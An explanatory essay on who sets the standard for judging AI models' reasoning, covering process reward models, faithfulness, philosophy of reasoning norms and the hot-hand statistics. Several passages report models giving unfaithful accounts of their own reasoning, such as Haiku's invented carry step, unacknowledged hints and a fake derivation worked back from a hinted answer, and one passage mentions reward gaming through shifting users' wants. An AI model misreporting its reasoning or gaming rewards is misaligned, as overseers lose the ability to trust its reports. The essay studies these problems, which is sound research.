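# Who defines the correct reasoning an AI model is checked against

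## What it means to check a model's reasoning against a standard

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out the steps behind an answer as well as the answer. Checking those steps means comparing them with a standard, such as a textbook method, a specialist's opinion or a solution written in advance. People usually supply the standard. Developers use the comparison to train models as well as to grade them, so whoever supplies the standard has some say in how later models reason.

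The difficulties show up even in primary-school arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a study of how the model reaches this answer, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains in plain language. The researchers used interpretability tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal activity. They broke that activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something a person can recognise, and traced which features influence which others.

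The researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" feeding a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digit and works like a memorised table, where numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the computation in that same conversation and found the two paths again.

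It is hard to say what, if anything, is wrong here. The answer is right, and the method is unusual but has no obvious defect. Knowing the last digit leaves candidates ten apart, so the one nearest the rough estimate is the true sum whenever the estimate is off by less than five, and here it is off by three. The other possible fault is in the model's report of its method, which describes a good way to add but apparently not the way the model added. Anthropic suggests the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

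Even the fault in the report is open to argument. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class the case as a "latent shortcut", by which they mean an internal route that the text leaves out, and they call accounts of this kind "lossy, not false". That seems too kind. Leaving out the memorised table is an omission, but the carried 1 is an extra step, and the tracing turned up nothing that corresponds to it. (The tools capture only part of the computation, so a carry could in principle be hiding in the rest.)

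A checker who read only the model's explanation would approve a procedure that the model probably never ran. If the checker examined the model's internal computation but accepted only the school method, they would reject a procedure that works.

### Outcome checks and process checks

An outcome check looks only at the final answer or result. A process check looks at the steps, or the internal computation, that led to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of the two as ways of training a model, using grade-school word problems. One model learned to imitate solutions that people had written out in full, and another learned only from whether its final answers were right. They got final answers wrong at almost the same rate, 22.3% and 23.5%. Human annotators then looked for bad steps in solutions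 with correct answers, and found at least one in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's.

Those percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the raters' marks are combined. The 19.8% is an average across raters. Counting only the errors that both raters marked lowers it to 7.9%, and counting any error that either rater marked raises it to 31.7%.

One of the faulty solutions is to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day has two days in it, multiplied six by two and answered 12. An outcome check passes this solution because the answer is right, but a process check fails it because the written steps don't make sense. Uesato and colleagues chose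 it as an example of bad reasoning, and it makes a good case for process checks. However, every multiplication in it is correct, and we can't tell from the text whether the computation behind the nonsensical sentences was also nonsensical.

A process check can therefore examine either the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, or the internal computation, which takes interpretability tools to read. (The "carried the 1" explanation raises the same problem as a chain of thought, although it came afterwards, in reply to a question.) Nearly all process checks in practice read the text, because it is readily available and in English. Uesato and colleagues themselves warned that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

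Later experiments support the warning. When experimenters put an answer in the prompt as a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to a review by Barez and colleagues. Both models date from early 2025. Barez and colleagues concede that other researchers think such tests overstate the problem.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each point in the models' own written reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. By this measure, a step matters if adding it changes that frequency. In one geometry solution, two steps read almost alike, both of them self-checks that begin with a suspected error. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language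 models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed.

For now, checking a model's reasoning mostly means checking what it writes. Reading the model's internals avoids some of the problems with this, but it is slow and incomplete. Anthropic estimated that understanding what its tools showed took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and even then the tools captured only a fraction of the total computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how content moves through a model's layers with how it appears in the written steps, on the hypothesis that honest and misleading chains of thought produce different patterns.

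### Process reward models

Nobody can read every step that a model writes during training, so developers automate the reading. A process reward model scores each step of another model's written reasoning. It usually learns from labels, such as good, neutral or bad, that people or programs have given to individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores together to get one score for a whole solution. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a score of about 60%, so a long solution can score much lower than any of its steps.

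The simplest way to use a process reward model is to score many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. On recent American school exams and mathematics contests, the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues selected a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time when choosing among 100 per question, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes further uses, including guiding a model's search while it is still working and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The training labels need not come from people, or even apply to individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a process reward model on just 3,200 solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer is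 correct, on the theory that a model that checks steps well will also predict outcomes well.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the Lightman results, listed as a benefit that the method trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". That description is accurate, but endorsed reasoning isn't necessarily correct. People can endorse a wrong step or fail to endorse a right one, and the process reward model will reproduce either tendency across more steps than any group of annotators could label.

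### The reference standard

In medicine, the method a test is checked against is called the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. A reference standard can make errors, whereas a gold standard would make none. Bossuyt and colleagues also point out that a test's measured accuracy can change when researchers define the reference standard differently, even if the test itself stays the same.

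*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that in most such studies nobody can establish the patient's true condition with certainty, so the study can only report how well the test and the reference standard agree. Suppose a reference standard is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and a new test is never wrong. The study will count the 10 disagreements as the new test's mistakes and report that it is 90% accurate, and nobody could tell from the data that the reference standard was wrong instead.

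A model's reasoning corresponds to the new test in the medical case, and the reference standard is whatever people compare that reasoning with to decide whether it is correct, such as an annotator's judgement, a worked solution or an expert panel's opinion. A false rejection is a verdict that sound reasoning is wrong, and a false acceptance is a verdict that unsound reasoning is right. Correctness is harder to define for reasoning than for a diagnosis, because a patient either has the disease or does not, whereas "correct" reasoning can mean several things. The same arithmetic applies, however, so if a model reasons better than its reference standard, some of its sound reasoning will be recorded as errors.

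### Plausible, faithful, correct

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse with correctness and with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the two in the form that researchers still use. Plausibility is how convincing an account of a model's reasoning is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately the account reflects the reasoning the model went through. They worried that a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, would take the explanation for the program's actual grounds. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

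An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is plausible but, as far as anyone can tell, unfaithful. A description of the two parallel paths would be far more faithful, but a teacher who read it in a pupil's work might well suspect the pupil of guessing.

An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though no highlight accurately described what the model did.

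Jacovi and Goldberg advised keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Known right answers do not help either, because an explanation method should also work when the model is mistaken. This leaves researchers with indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

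Whether a model's reasoning is correct is separate from whether its written account is faithful. A model that misunderstands a problem and writes down its misunderstanding exactly has given a faithful account of bad reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had a hard trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint to find the intermediate value that would lead to 4, which was 0.8, and presented the result as a derivation. The account was plausible but unfaithful, and the reasoning was also bad. The written steps can also contain errors that the model's computation doesn't depend on. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. A marker checking each step will fail the solution at the 16, although the model had evidently found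 the right value some other way.

Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether a faithful chain of thought must be sound. They list soundness among the four conditions that together make a chain of thought faithful, but also say it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second statement is better. If faithfulness required soundness, a chain of thought could never faithfully report a model's mistake, which is what people looking for mistakes most want it to do.

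### Why check the process at all

The problems with process checks make it appealing to check only final answers. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome checks for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process checks for other tasks.

For some tasks, checking the final answer is not enough, because an unreliable method can still produce a right answer. A diagnostic model may rely on an accidental feature of its training images and score well until a hospital changes its scanner. The word-problem experiments contain a hint of the same problem. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of questions on which a reward model had least confidence. Errors on the remaining questions fell about fivefold for models that had learned from written-out solutions, but only about threefold for the model that had learned from final answers. Better steps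 may make it easier to tell which answers to trust, though the researchers said the effect needed more study.

In other tasks, nobody can check the answer directly, or nobody can check it in time. Lightman and colleagues used problems whose answers a program can check, but said they did not expect this to be possible in more complex domains. Sometimes the model can influence the only measure of the outcome. For example, a model that learns from users' reported satisfaction may learn to shift what users want towards things that are easier to supply. Approving each action on its merits removes the reward for doing this.

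Process checks, however, require more expertise from the people who make them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Engineers can train a system on power consumption and chip area without knowing how to produce a good layout, but they need detailed knowledge of chip design to judge its decisions one by one. If the system then finds a way of laying out chips that no engineer has used, the people marking its steps will be judging something outside their expertise.

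## What "correct reasoning" can mean

An engineer who objects to a system's decision about a chip layout might mean that the decision breaks the design rules, that decisions like it usually turn out badly, that this particular layout is now on course to fail, that no engineer would have made that decision, or only that she isn't convinced. Any one of these objections can be valid when the others aren't. They correspond to five senses of "correct", and the result of a process check depends on which sense its designers had in mind.

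### Five senses

A step is valid if it follows from what came before it, so that it cannot be false when everything before it is true. Researchers who build process reward models tend to combine validity with truth. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text. But a step that builds on an earlier mistake can be valid and still have a false conclusion. If a solution gives the side of a square as 6 when it should be 5, and then gives the area as 36, the area is false but the step to it is valid. Jia and colleagues call the correctness of such later steps ill-defined, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) looks only for the first wrong step for much the same reason. This avoids disputes over how to label later steps, but it also gives no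 credit for valid reasoning that follows a mistake.

Reliability is a property of methods rather than single steps. It is the probability that a method gives a true or successful result on a case drawn from a given range, and it means little unless that range is stated. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a toad that learns from one bad experience to avoid a foul-tasting species of millipede, which is a good way to choose food where toads live. But the same toad will keep swallowing metal pellets that someone rolls past it until it is full of them.

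A way of reasoning can also be useful even if its conclusions are usually false. Rats that fall ill up to twelve hours after eating something with an unusual taste will avoid that taste afterwards, even when experimenters caused the illness with radiation. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with strange food. If so, a rat that "concludes" the food was to blame is usually wrong, but skipping many harmless meals may be better than eating one poisonous one. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout base their account of excellent reasoning on both reliability and efficiency.

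Promise concerns where a piece of reasoning is heading. If s stands for the steps so far, its promise is

V(s) = P(right final answer | steps so far).

Researchers can estimate V(s), the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, by restarting a model from that point many times. If 40 of 50 restarts end in the right answer, V(s) is about 0.8. The estimate depends on who continues the work, since a mathematician may be able to finish a half-written proof that a pupil could not. Two process reward models can also score different things. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some researchers define a process reward model as an estimate of this chance, while they themselves want it to judge whether each step is correct.

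Reasoning conforms to expert practice when it matches what trained people do in the same situation, or what they would allow, which is usually broader. Reasoning is acceptable when a particular judge approves of it, such as an annotator, a customer or another model. Calling it acceptable means nothing until someone names the judge. OpenAI was describing acceptability when it wrote of reasoning "endorsed by humans".

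### Three small examples

A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 crosses out the 6 in each number and writes 1/4. Of two solvers asked for the prime factors of 1001, one tries every whole number from 2 upwards, and the other writes only "1001 = 7 × 11 × 13".

| | Crossing out the sixes | Exhaustive search | The bare line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | fails | meets | meets |
| Reliability | fails over most ranges | meets, if the number is small | no verdict |
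| Promise | meets | meets for 1001, fails for huge numbers | meets |
| Conformity | fails | experts allow it but would do less work | meets, except where the rule is to show working |
| Acceptability | passes a judge who reads only answers | passes a patient judge | passes a judge who multiplies it out |

The pupil's answer is right, but the sixes are digits, not factors. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number leaves its value unchanged, but crossing out a shared digit is not generally the same as dividing. There are 360 fractions below 1 with the same shape as 16/64, meaning two-digit numbers without zeros, where the last digit on top is also the first digit below. Each can be written (10a + b)/(10b + c), and crossing out b leaves a/c. Cross-multiplying shows that the two are equal only when 10ab = c(9a + b), which is true for four of the 360: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and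 49/98. On 13/32, for example, the method wrongly gives 1/2. It is right for about 1% of these fractions, but it would get full marks on a test made up of only those four.

Judging a step by its promise, meaning how likely it is to lead to the right answer, gives the wrong result here. A pupil who has just crossed out the sixes in 16/64 only has to copy down 1/4, so V(s) is close to 1, and step labels based on promise would mark the crossing-out as good. Jia and colleagues object to such labels because they let a step's score depend on what comes after it. Their own method starts from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. But it learns from final answers and treats a solution with a right answer as free of errors, so the pupil's work would enter the training data as an example of sound reasoning.

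The exhaustive search has the opposite problem. It tries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, divides 1001 by 7 to get 143, then continues with 143 until it finds 11 and 13. Each division is correct, and the search cannot miss a factor because it tries them all. A mathematician would skip 4 and 6, since any number they divide is also divisible by 2, but would accept the longer version as a proof. If the same search is run on a six-hundred-digit number that is the product of two primes of similar length, every step is still valid, but finishing would take far longer than the age of the universe. Its promise under any realistic time limit is practically zero, so its steps would fail a check for promise even though they would all pass a check for validity.

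The line "1001 = 7 × 11 × 13", with no working shown, takes a few seconds to check. 7 × 11 is 77, 77 × 13 is 1001, and all three factors are prime. The line is valid because it follows from the rules of arithmetic, whether the writer remembered it, guessed it or searched for the factors on scrap paper. It can't be called reliable or unreliable, because reliability applies to methods and a single line isn't a method. If a model produced such lines for a thousand different numbers, someone could multiply out the factors and measure how often the lines were right, but they still wouldn't know how the model produced them.

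Many mathematicians would write the line as it stands. An examiner whose marking scheme requires working would take marks off, and if the lost marks are meant to show that the reasoning is unsound, rather than that the working is missing, that is a false rejection. The examiner reasonably wants to know whether the pupil could do it again with another number, but that is a question about the pupil's reliability, which the line doesn't answer.

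### Where a norm of reasoning gets its authority

Someone has to say which rules of inference are valid, even though validity may seem not to depend on anyone's opinion. In the eighteenth century, David Hume raised this problem for reasoning from experience. He asked what justifies people in expecting bread to nourish them tomorrow because it has in the past, when there is no contradiction in supposing that it will poison them instead.

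In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the influential answer that rules and particular inferences justify each other. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) sets out his account before attacking it. People drop a rule that leads to conclusions they cannot accept, and they reject a conclusion that breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. Whatever survives this adjustment is justified, and Goodman thought it pointless to ask for any further guarantee. The pupil could discover the mistake about fractions in this way. The crossing-out rule turns 13/32 into 1/2, but the pupil can see that 13 is not half of 32 and so has to drop the rule.

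Goodman conceded that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and named its end state "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

If people build norms from human judgement, it is hard to see how human judgement could be wrong on a large scale. *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), by the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, concludes that it can't. As Stich lays out the argument, a theory of how people ought to reason has to start from intuitions about particular inferences and look for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist's theory of people's underlying ability to reason is built from the same intuitions in the same way. The two theories must therefore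 be identical, and no experiment can show that the underlying ability is defective. Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he thought these were failures of performance, caused by inattention or poor memory. In his view, they no more reveal a faulty ability to reason than a slip of the tongue reveals that someone can't speak English.

Some striking experiments supported Cohen's opponents. In one, Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which covers they would have to remove to test the rule that every card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. The correct choices are the card showing a circle on its left half and the card showing no circle on its right half. Five of 128 university students answered correctly. Some who had chosen only the first card then saw the second uncovered. They agreed that it broke the rule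 but still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

The experiments also offer some support for Cohen, although Stich does not use them that way. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. The two tasks have the same logic, so people seem to have an ability that they often fail to apply, as Cohen's theory would predict.

Stich objects to Cohen's view because people may differ in their underlying reasoning ability. A Korean and a Frenchman have different linguistic abilities, and nobody needs to decide which language is correct. But if people's reasoning abilities differ in the same way, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them. Cohen could say that each set is right for the person who has it, but then a bad inference is correct as long as the person making it consistently reasons badly.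 He could side with the majority, but most people seem to ignore statistical effects that statisticians take into account. The objection depends on how much people differ, which Stich rightly treats as an empirical question.

Stich and Nisbett had made a similar objection to Goodman a year before Cohen's paper. Their main example was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely the longer it has not come up. Many gamblers bet by this rule and would probably endorse it if asked. Henry Coppée taught it in an 1874 logic textbook, where he wrote that a missing face of the dice "must come". For such people the rule and the practice agree, so on Goodman's account the gambler's fallacy is justified.

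In another of their examples, 581 patients recover with a medical treatment and 83 do not. Without it, 287 recover and 41 do not. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, but many people who see these counts conclude that the treatment helps, because so many treated patients got better.

One could defend Goodman by arguing that people who accept these rules have not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agreed that people who believe the gambler's fallacy will often give it up when asked how earlier throws could affect the next one. But they had also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that extra tails must follow a run of heads for the totals to even out. For moral reasons, they stopped before converting anyone, so their claim that bad rules are probably as easy to teach as good ones remains a guess. They also admitted that some of their cases rely heavily on anecdote.

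Later versions of reflective equilibrium require more. In the "wide" version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person has to consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields. A gambler who did all that would have to reconcile the rule with the physics of dice, and would probably end up rejecting it. But the encyclopedia also calls the full procedure impossibly demanding, and an annotator who labels a few hundred steps in a day is not going to carry it out.

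Stich and Nisbett's first repair was to count a rule as justified if it agreed with the considered practice of the relevant experts. The gambler's own acceptance of a rule would then no longer justify it. Most AI developers do something close to this when they hire mathematicians or doctors to write a reference standard. Stich and Nisbett then found that this definition makes it a contradiction to say "the experts reject this rule, but it is justified". Someone who says that may well be wrong, but the claim is coherent and occasionally turns out to be true.

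Stich and Nisbett therefore settled on a looser account, in which calling a rule justified means that it agrees with the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Most speakers mean the recognised experts, but a rebel means someone else, possibly only himself. Stich and Nisbett accepted that some disputes over whose judgement counts would then have no rational resolution and would be settled, like political disputes, by power, personality and accident. Stich later gave up reflective equilibrium as a test of reasoning. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* he also argued against using truth as the measure, which would remove the usual reason for caring about reliability.

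The looser account plausibly describes how people use the word "justified". But it gives little help to someone who has to choose a reference standard, because it implies only that the choice will reflect whom the chooser trusts. It also leaves out the possibility of a rebel and an expert finding something they can both check, as anyone can check that 7 × 11 × 13 is 1001.

Even a complete and undisputed list of valid rules would not be enough to judge much of reasoning. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) pointed out that reasoning often means giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones, and that the principles of logic are not directly rules for doing either. Suppose someone believes that a shop opens at nine every weekday and that today is Tuesday, but finds it locked at ten. The two beliefs are logically inconsistent with the locked door, but no rule of logic determines whether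 to doubt the opening hours, the day or the lock.

Harman's point also applies, in another form, to solving a set problem, even though the solver is revising few beliefs, if any. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption the writer thinks is false, and it mostly requires that each step follow from what came before. But at every stage an unlimited number of valid steps are available, and nearly all of them are useless. If 1001 is divisible by 7, for example, it follows that 1001 is divisible by 7 or the moon is made of cheese. The rules of arithmetic also allow the solver to try 4 after 3 or to skip it. Someone who wants to judge the choice of steps as well as their validity has to rely on promise, reliability or what experts would do.

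### The hot hand

Experts' standards can contain mistakes, and one well-known mistake lasted 33 years. Almost all basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief and called it a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". The belief became a standard example of human irrationality, partly because professionals still held it after researchers told them it was false.

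Their central experiment used 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each from a distance at which they would make about half. The researchers expected a steady shooter, whose odds never change, to do equally well after hits and after misses. The players came close to that standard. On average they hit 49% of shots that followed three or more hits in a row and 45% of those that followed three or more misses, a gap small enough that chance could easily produce it.

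That standard is wrong, even though it seems too obvious to need defending. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) shows why with a coin example. Someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down the result of each flip that follows a head, and works out what share of those results are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences of flips.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
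|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none to count |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none to count |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the sequences give a share, and those shares average (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, whereas most people expect 1/2.

Each flip is independent of the last, and the table is consistent with that. Eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The difference comes from averaging by sequence. HHH supplies two of the four heads but counts as only one sequence out of six, the same as HTT, which supplies a single tail. Heads that follow heads tend to cluster in the same sequences, so an average over sequences gives them too little weight.

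Gilovich and colleagues computed a share for each player and then averaged over players, so their figures had the same bias. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. At 100 shots, a steady 50% shooter would still be expected to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses on this measure. Equal hit rates would therefore have been evidence of a hot hand.

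Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures player by player, and the average gap rose from 3 points to 13. (The starting figure is 3 rather than 4 because it excludes one player who never made three shots in a row.) For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points above the median. After the correction, 19 of the 25 remaining players shot better after hits, and for five of them the effect was statistically significant on its own. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared each player's record with rearrangements of the same hits and misses, a method that doesn't have this bias, and reached the same conclusion. A later study of Olympic players had found a gap of −2 points with only 40 shots each. The bias with that few shots is about −20, so the corrected gap is around +18.

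Fans held the unpopular view here, and the experts' test was in reflective equilibrium. When Miller and Sanjurjo informally asked researchers and students, nearly all of them expected the share of heads to be one half. If agreement with expert practice were enough to justify a rule, the flawed test would have been justified until 2018. A language model that said the hot hand was real would have been marked wrong against a psychology textbook from before that year.

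How the dispute was settled also counts against Stich and Nisbett's comparison with politics. Miller and Sanjurjo made their case with a proof, without needing power or personality, and anyone who doubts it can start by checking the eight sequences. Stich and Nisbett could answer that both sides already accepted probability theory and so agreed on the authority that mattered. That is true, and it suggests looking for standards both sides can check before deciding whose judgement to trust.

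The correction supports only part of what fans believe. It supports the claim that hot streaks exist, at least in controlled shooting, and that believing in them is not an illusion. It doesn't show that people judge the size of the effect correctly or can tell when a player is hot. Miller and Sanjurjo think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that professionals sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, and players may also respond too strongly to a real one. There is some evidence that players can judge these things. In a re-analysis of bets from the 1985 study, shooting percentages were about 7 points higher when the bettors, who were college players, had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professionals ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits, and their rankings matched the results fairly well even though they hadn't watched the shooting. Because both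 groups were players, these results are weak evidence about fans.

Gilovich and colleagues also attributed the belief to people's tendency to see streaks in random sequences. The error in their measure of shooting doesn't affect that explanation. Fans may be right about basketball and still see hot streaks in a series of coin flips. If so, they reached a true conclusion in much the same way as the pupil reached 1/4.

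## How the standard is written into step-by-step checks

A process reward model learns from its labels what a correct step looks like, so how developers produce the labels determines which sense of "correct" the model applies. They can pay people to mark each step, or have a model continue from the step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. They can also compare the steps with a reference derivation, or have another language model judge them.

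### Rules for human annotators

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset Lightman and colleagues built for their 2023 experiments and then released. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and annotators rated each step good, neutral or bad.

Under the written instructions, a good step contains no errors, fits what came before, takes an annotator no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and is something "a smart human might try". Annotators may use a calculator or a quick web search. A step that takes pencil and paper to check is bad, on the grounds that the model didn't explain it well enough. A step is also bad if it relies on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick search.

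Under these rules, annotators consider whether a step is valid and true, whether a judge with half a minute would accept it, and whether a capable person would work that way. How promising the step is matters less. A step into an obvious dead end is bad, but a sensible attempt that fails later is still good, because the researchers wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts. Annotators don't assess reliability, since they judge steps and not methods.

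By these rules, "1001 = 7 × 11 × 13" is a good step because anyone with a calculator can confirm it. The exhaustive search for factors would get a lower rating. The instructions discuss a similar case, in which a solver looks for the last digit of 2^10000 by listing 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The annotator should rate the first few lines good but switch to neutral somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, even though every line is true, because the solver still hasn't noticed that the last digits repeat.

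That loss is small in practice. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as good when they scored solutions, so the line between neutral and bad matters most. (Their account of that line is not quite consistent. The main text allows a neutral step to be "subtly misleading", whereas the appendix requires it to be correct and reasonable.)

The label "bad" covers both false steps and steps that are hard to verify. A process reward model therefore gets the same signal from an error as from a true statement that takes a page of algebra to confirm. If an unfamiliar method contains such statements, an annotator who follows the rules must reject them even though they are true.

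One can defend the rule as a demand for clear explanation, since a solver can usually break a hard step into several easy ones. I​t is a reasonable thing to ask of a tutor or a textbook. The defence works for methods that people could follow slowly, but not for those that rest on an obscure result or need more small steps than anyone would read. (Proof checkers, which verify formal proofs mechanically, have no such time limit.)

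Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had shown annotators a reference solution next to the model's. Those annotators marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains an incorrect statement or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step after the mistake counted as incorrect, including any that followed validly from it.

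In a 2023 talk for OpenAI's forum, Hunter Lightman described the PRM800K annotators as mathematics and physics students, some of them doing PhDs, who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job with slightly better pay. To join the main phase, they had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also mixed control questions into the work, removed annotators whose quality dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These measures make the labels more consistent, but they also make the researchers the final authority, since an annotator who correctly disagreed with a researcher's label would have been marked wrong.

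The choice of solutions also matters. After a small first phase, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. Each of these solutions contains at least one mistake that the model missed, so selecting them is an efficient way to find false acceptances. In later simulations, random sampling needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar selection method.

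Nobody did a similar search for false rejections among solutions with right answers and low scores. Only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer. If the process reward model gave a sound but unfamiliar method low scores early on, people were unlikely to see that method and correct the scores.

### The first comparisons with outcome checks

Uesato and colleagues found that models trained on written-out solutions and models trained on final answers were about equally good at getting the answer, but those trained on written-out solutions made fewer mistakes in their steps. This difference remained when the researchers added a reward model to pick the best of 96 attempts. The model trained on written-out solutions then got 14.8% of answers wrong, and 4.4% of its right answers had at least one bad step. The model trained on final answers got 16.6% wrong, and 12.4% of its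 right answers had at least one bad step.

In both cases, the reward model had been trained only on final answers. Replacing it with one trained on human step labels lowered the 4.4% to 3.5%, a small gain given how noisy these figures are. The gain was small apparently because the answer-trained reward model had already learned to check steps. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Their results are better evidence for training on human solutions than for having people label steps.

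The case for step labels looked stronger on harder problems. On 500 MATH problems held out of training, Lightman and colleagues' process reward model picked a solution with the right answer from among many by GPT-4 78.2% of the time. In a talk for OpenAI, Lightman reported 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

These reward models were trained on different solutions. The answer-trained one had about ten times as many, but the step-labelled solutions had been chosen for being informative. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model instead of human annotators to label identical data for smaller models. The models trained on step labels did better at every data size. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which an outcome check labels as good.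 Lightman and colleagues also think the amount of data explains why Uesato's team saw so little difference in final answers, because a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels and the gap appears only with more data.

All of the results from PRM800K count correct final answers, so they judge the process check by an outcome check. They show that the annotators' rules help find right answers, but they provide little evidence about false rejections. A selector with hundreds of candidates can reject every unfamiliar solution without lowering its score, as long as a familiar one also reaches the answer.

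### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, especially for harder problems. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with a calculation. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated this by having a model called the "completer" finish the solution from that step several times.

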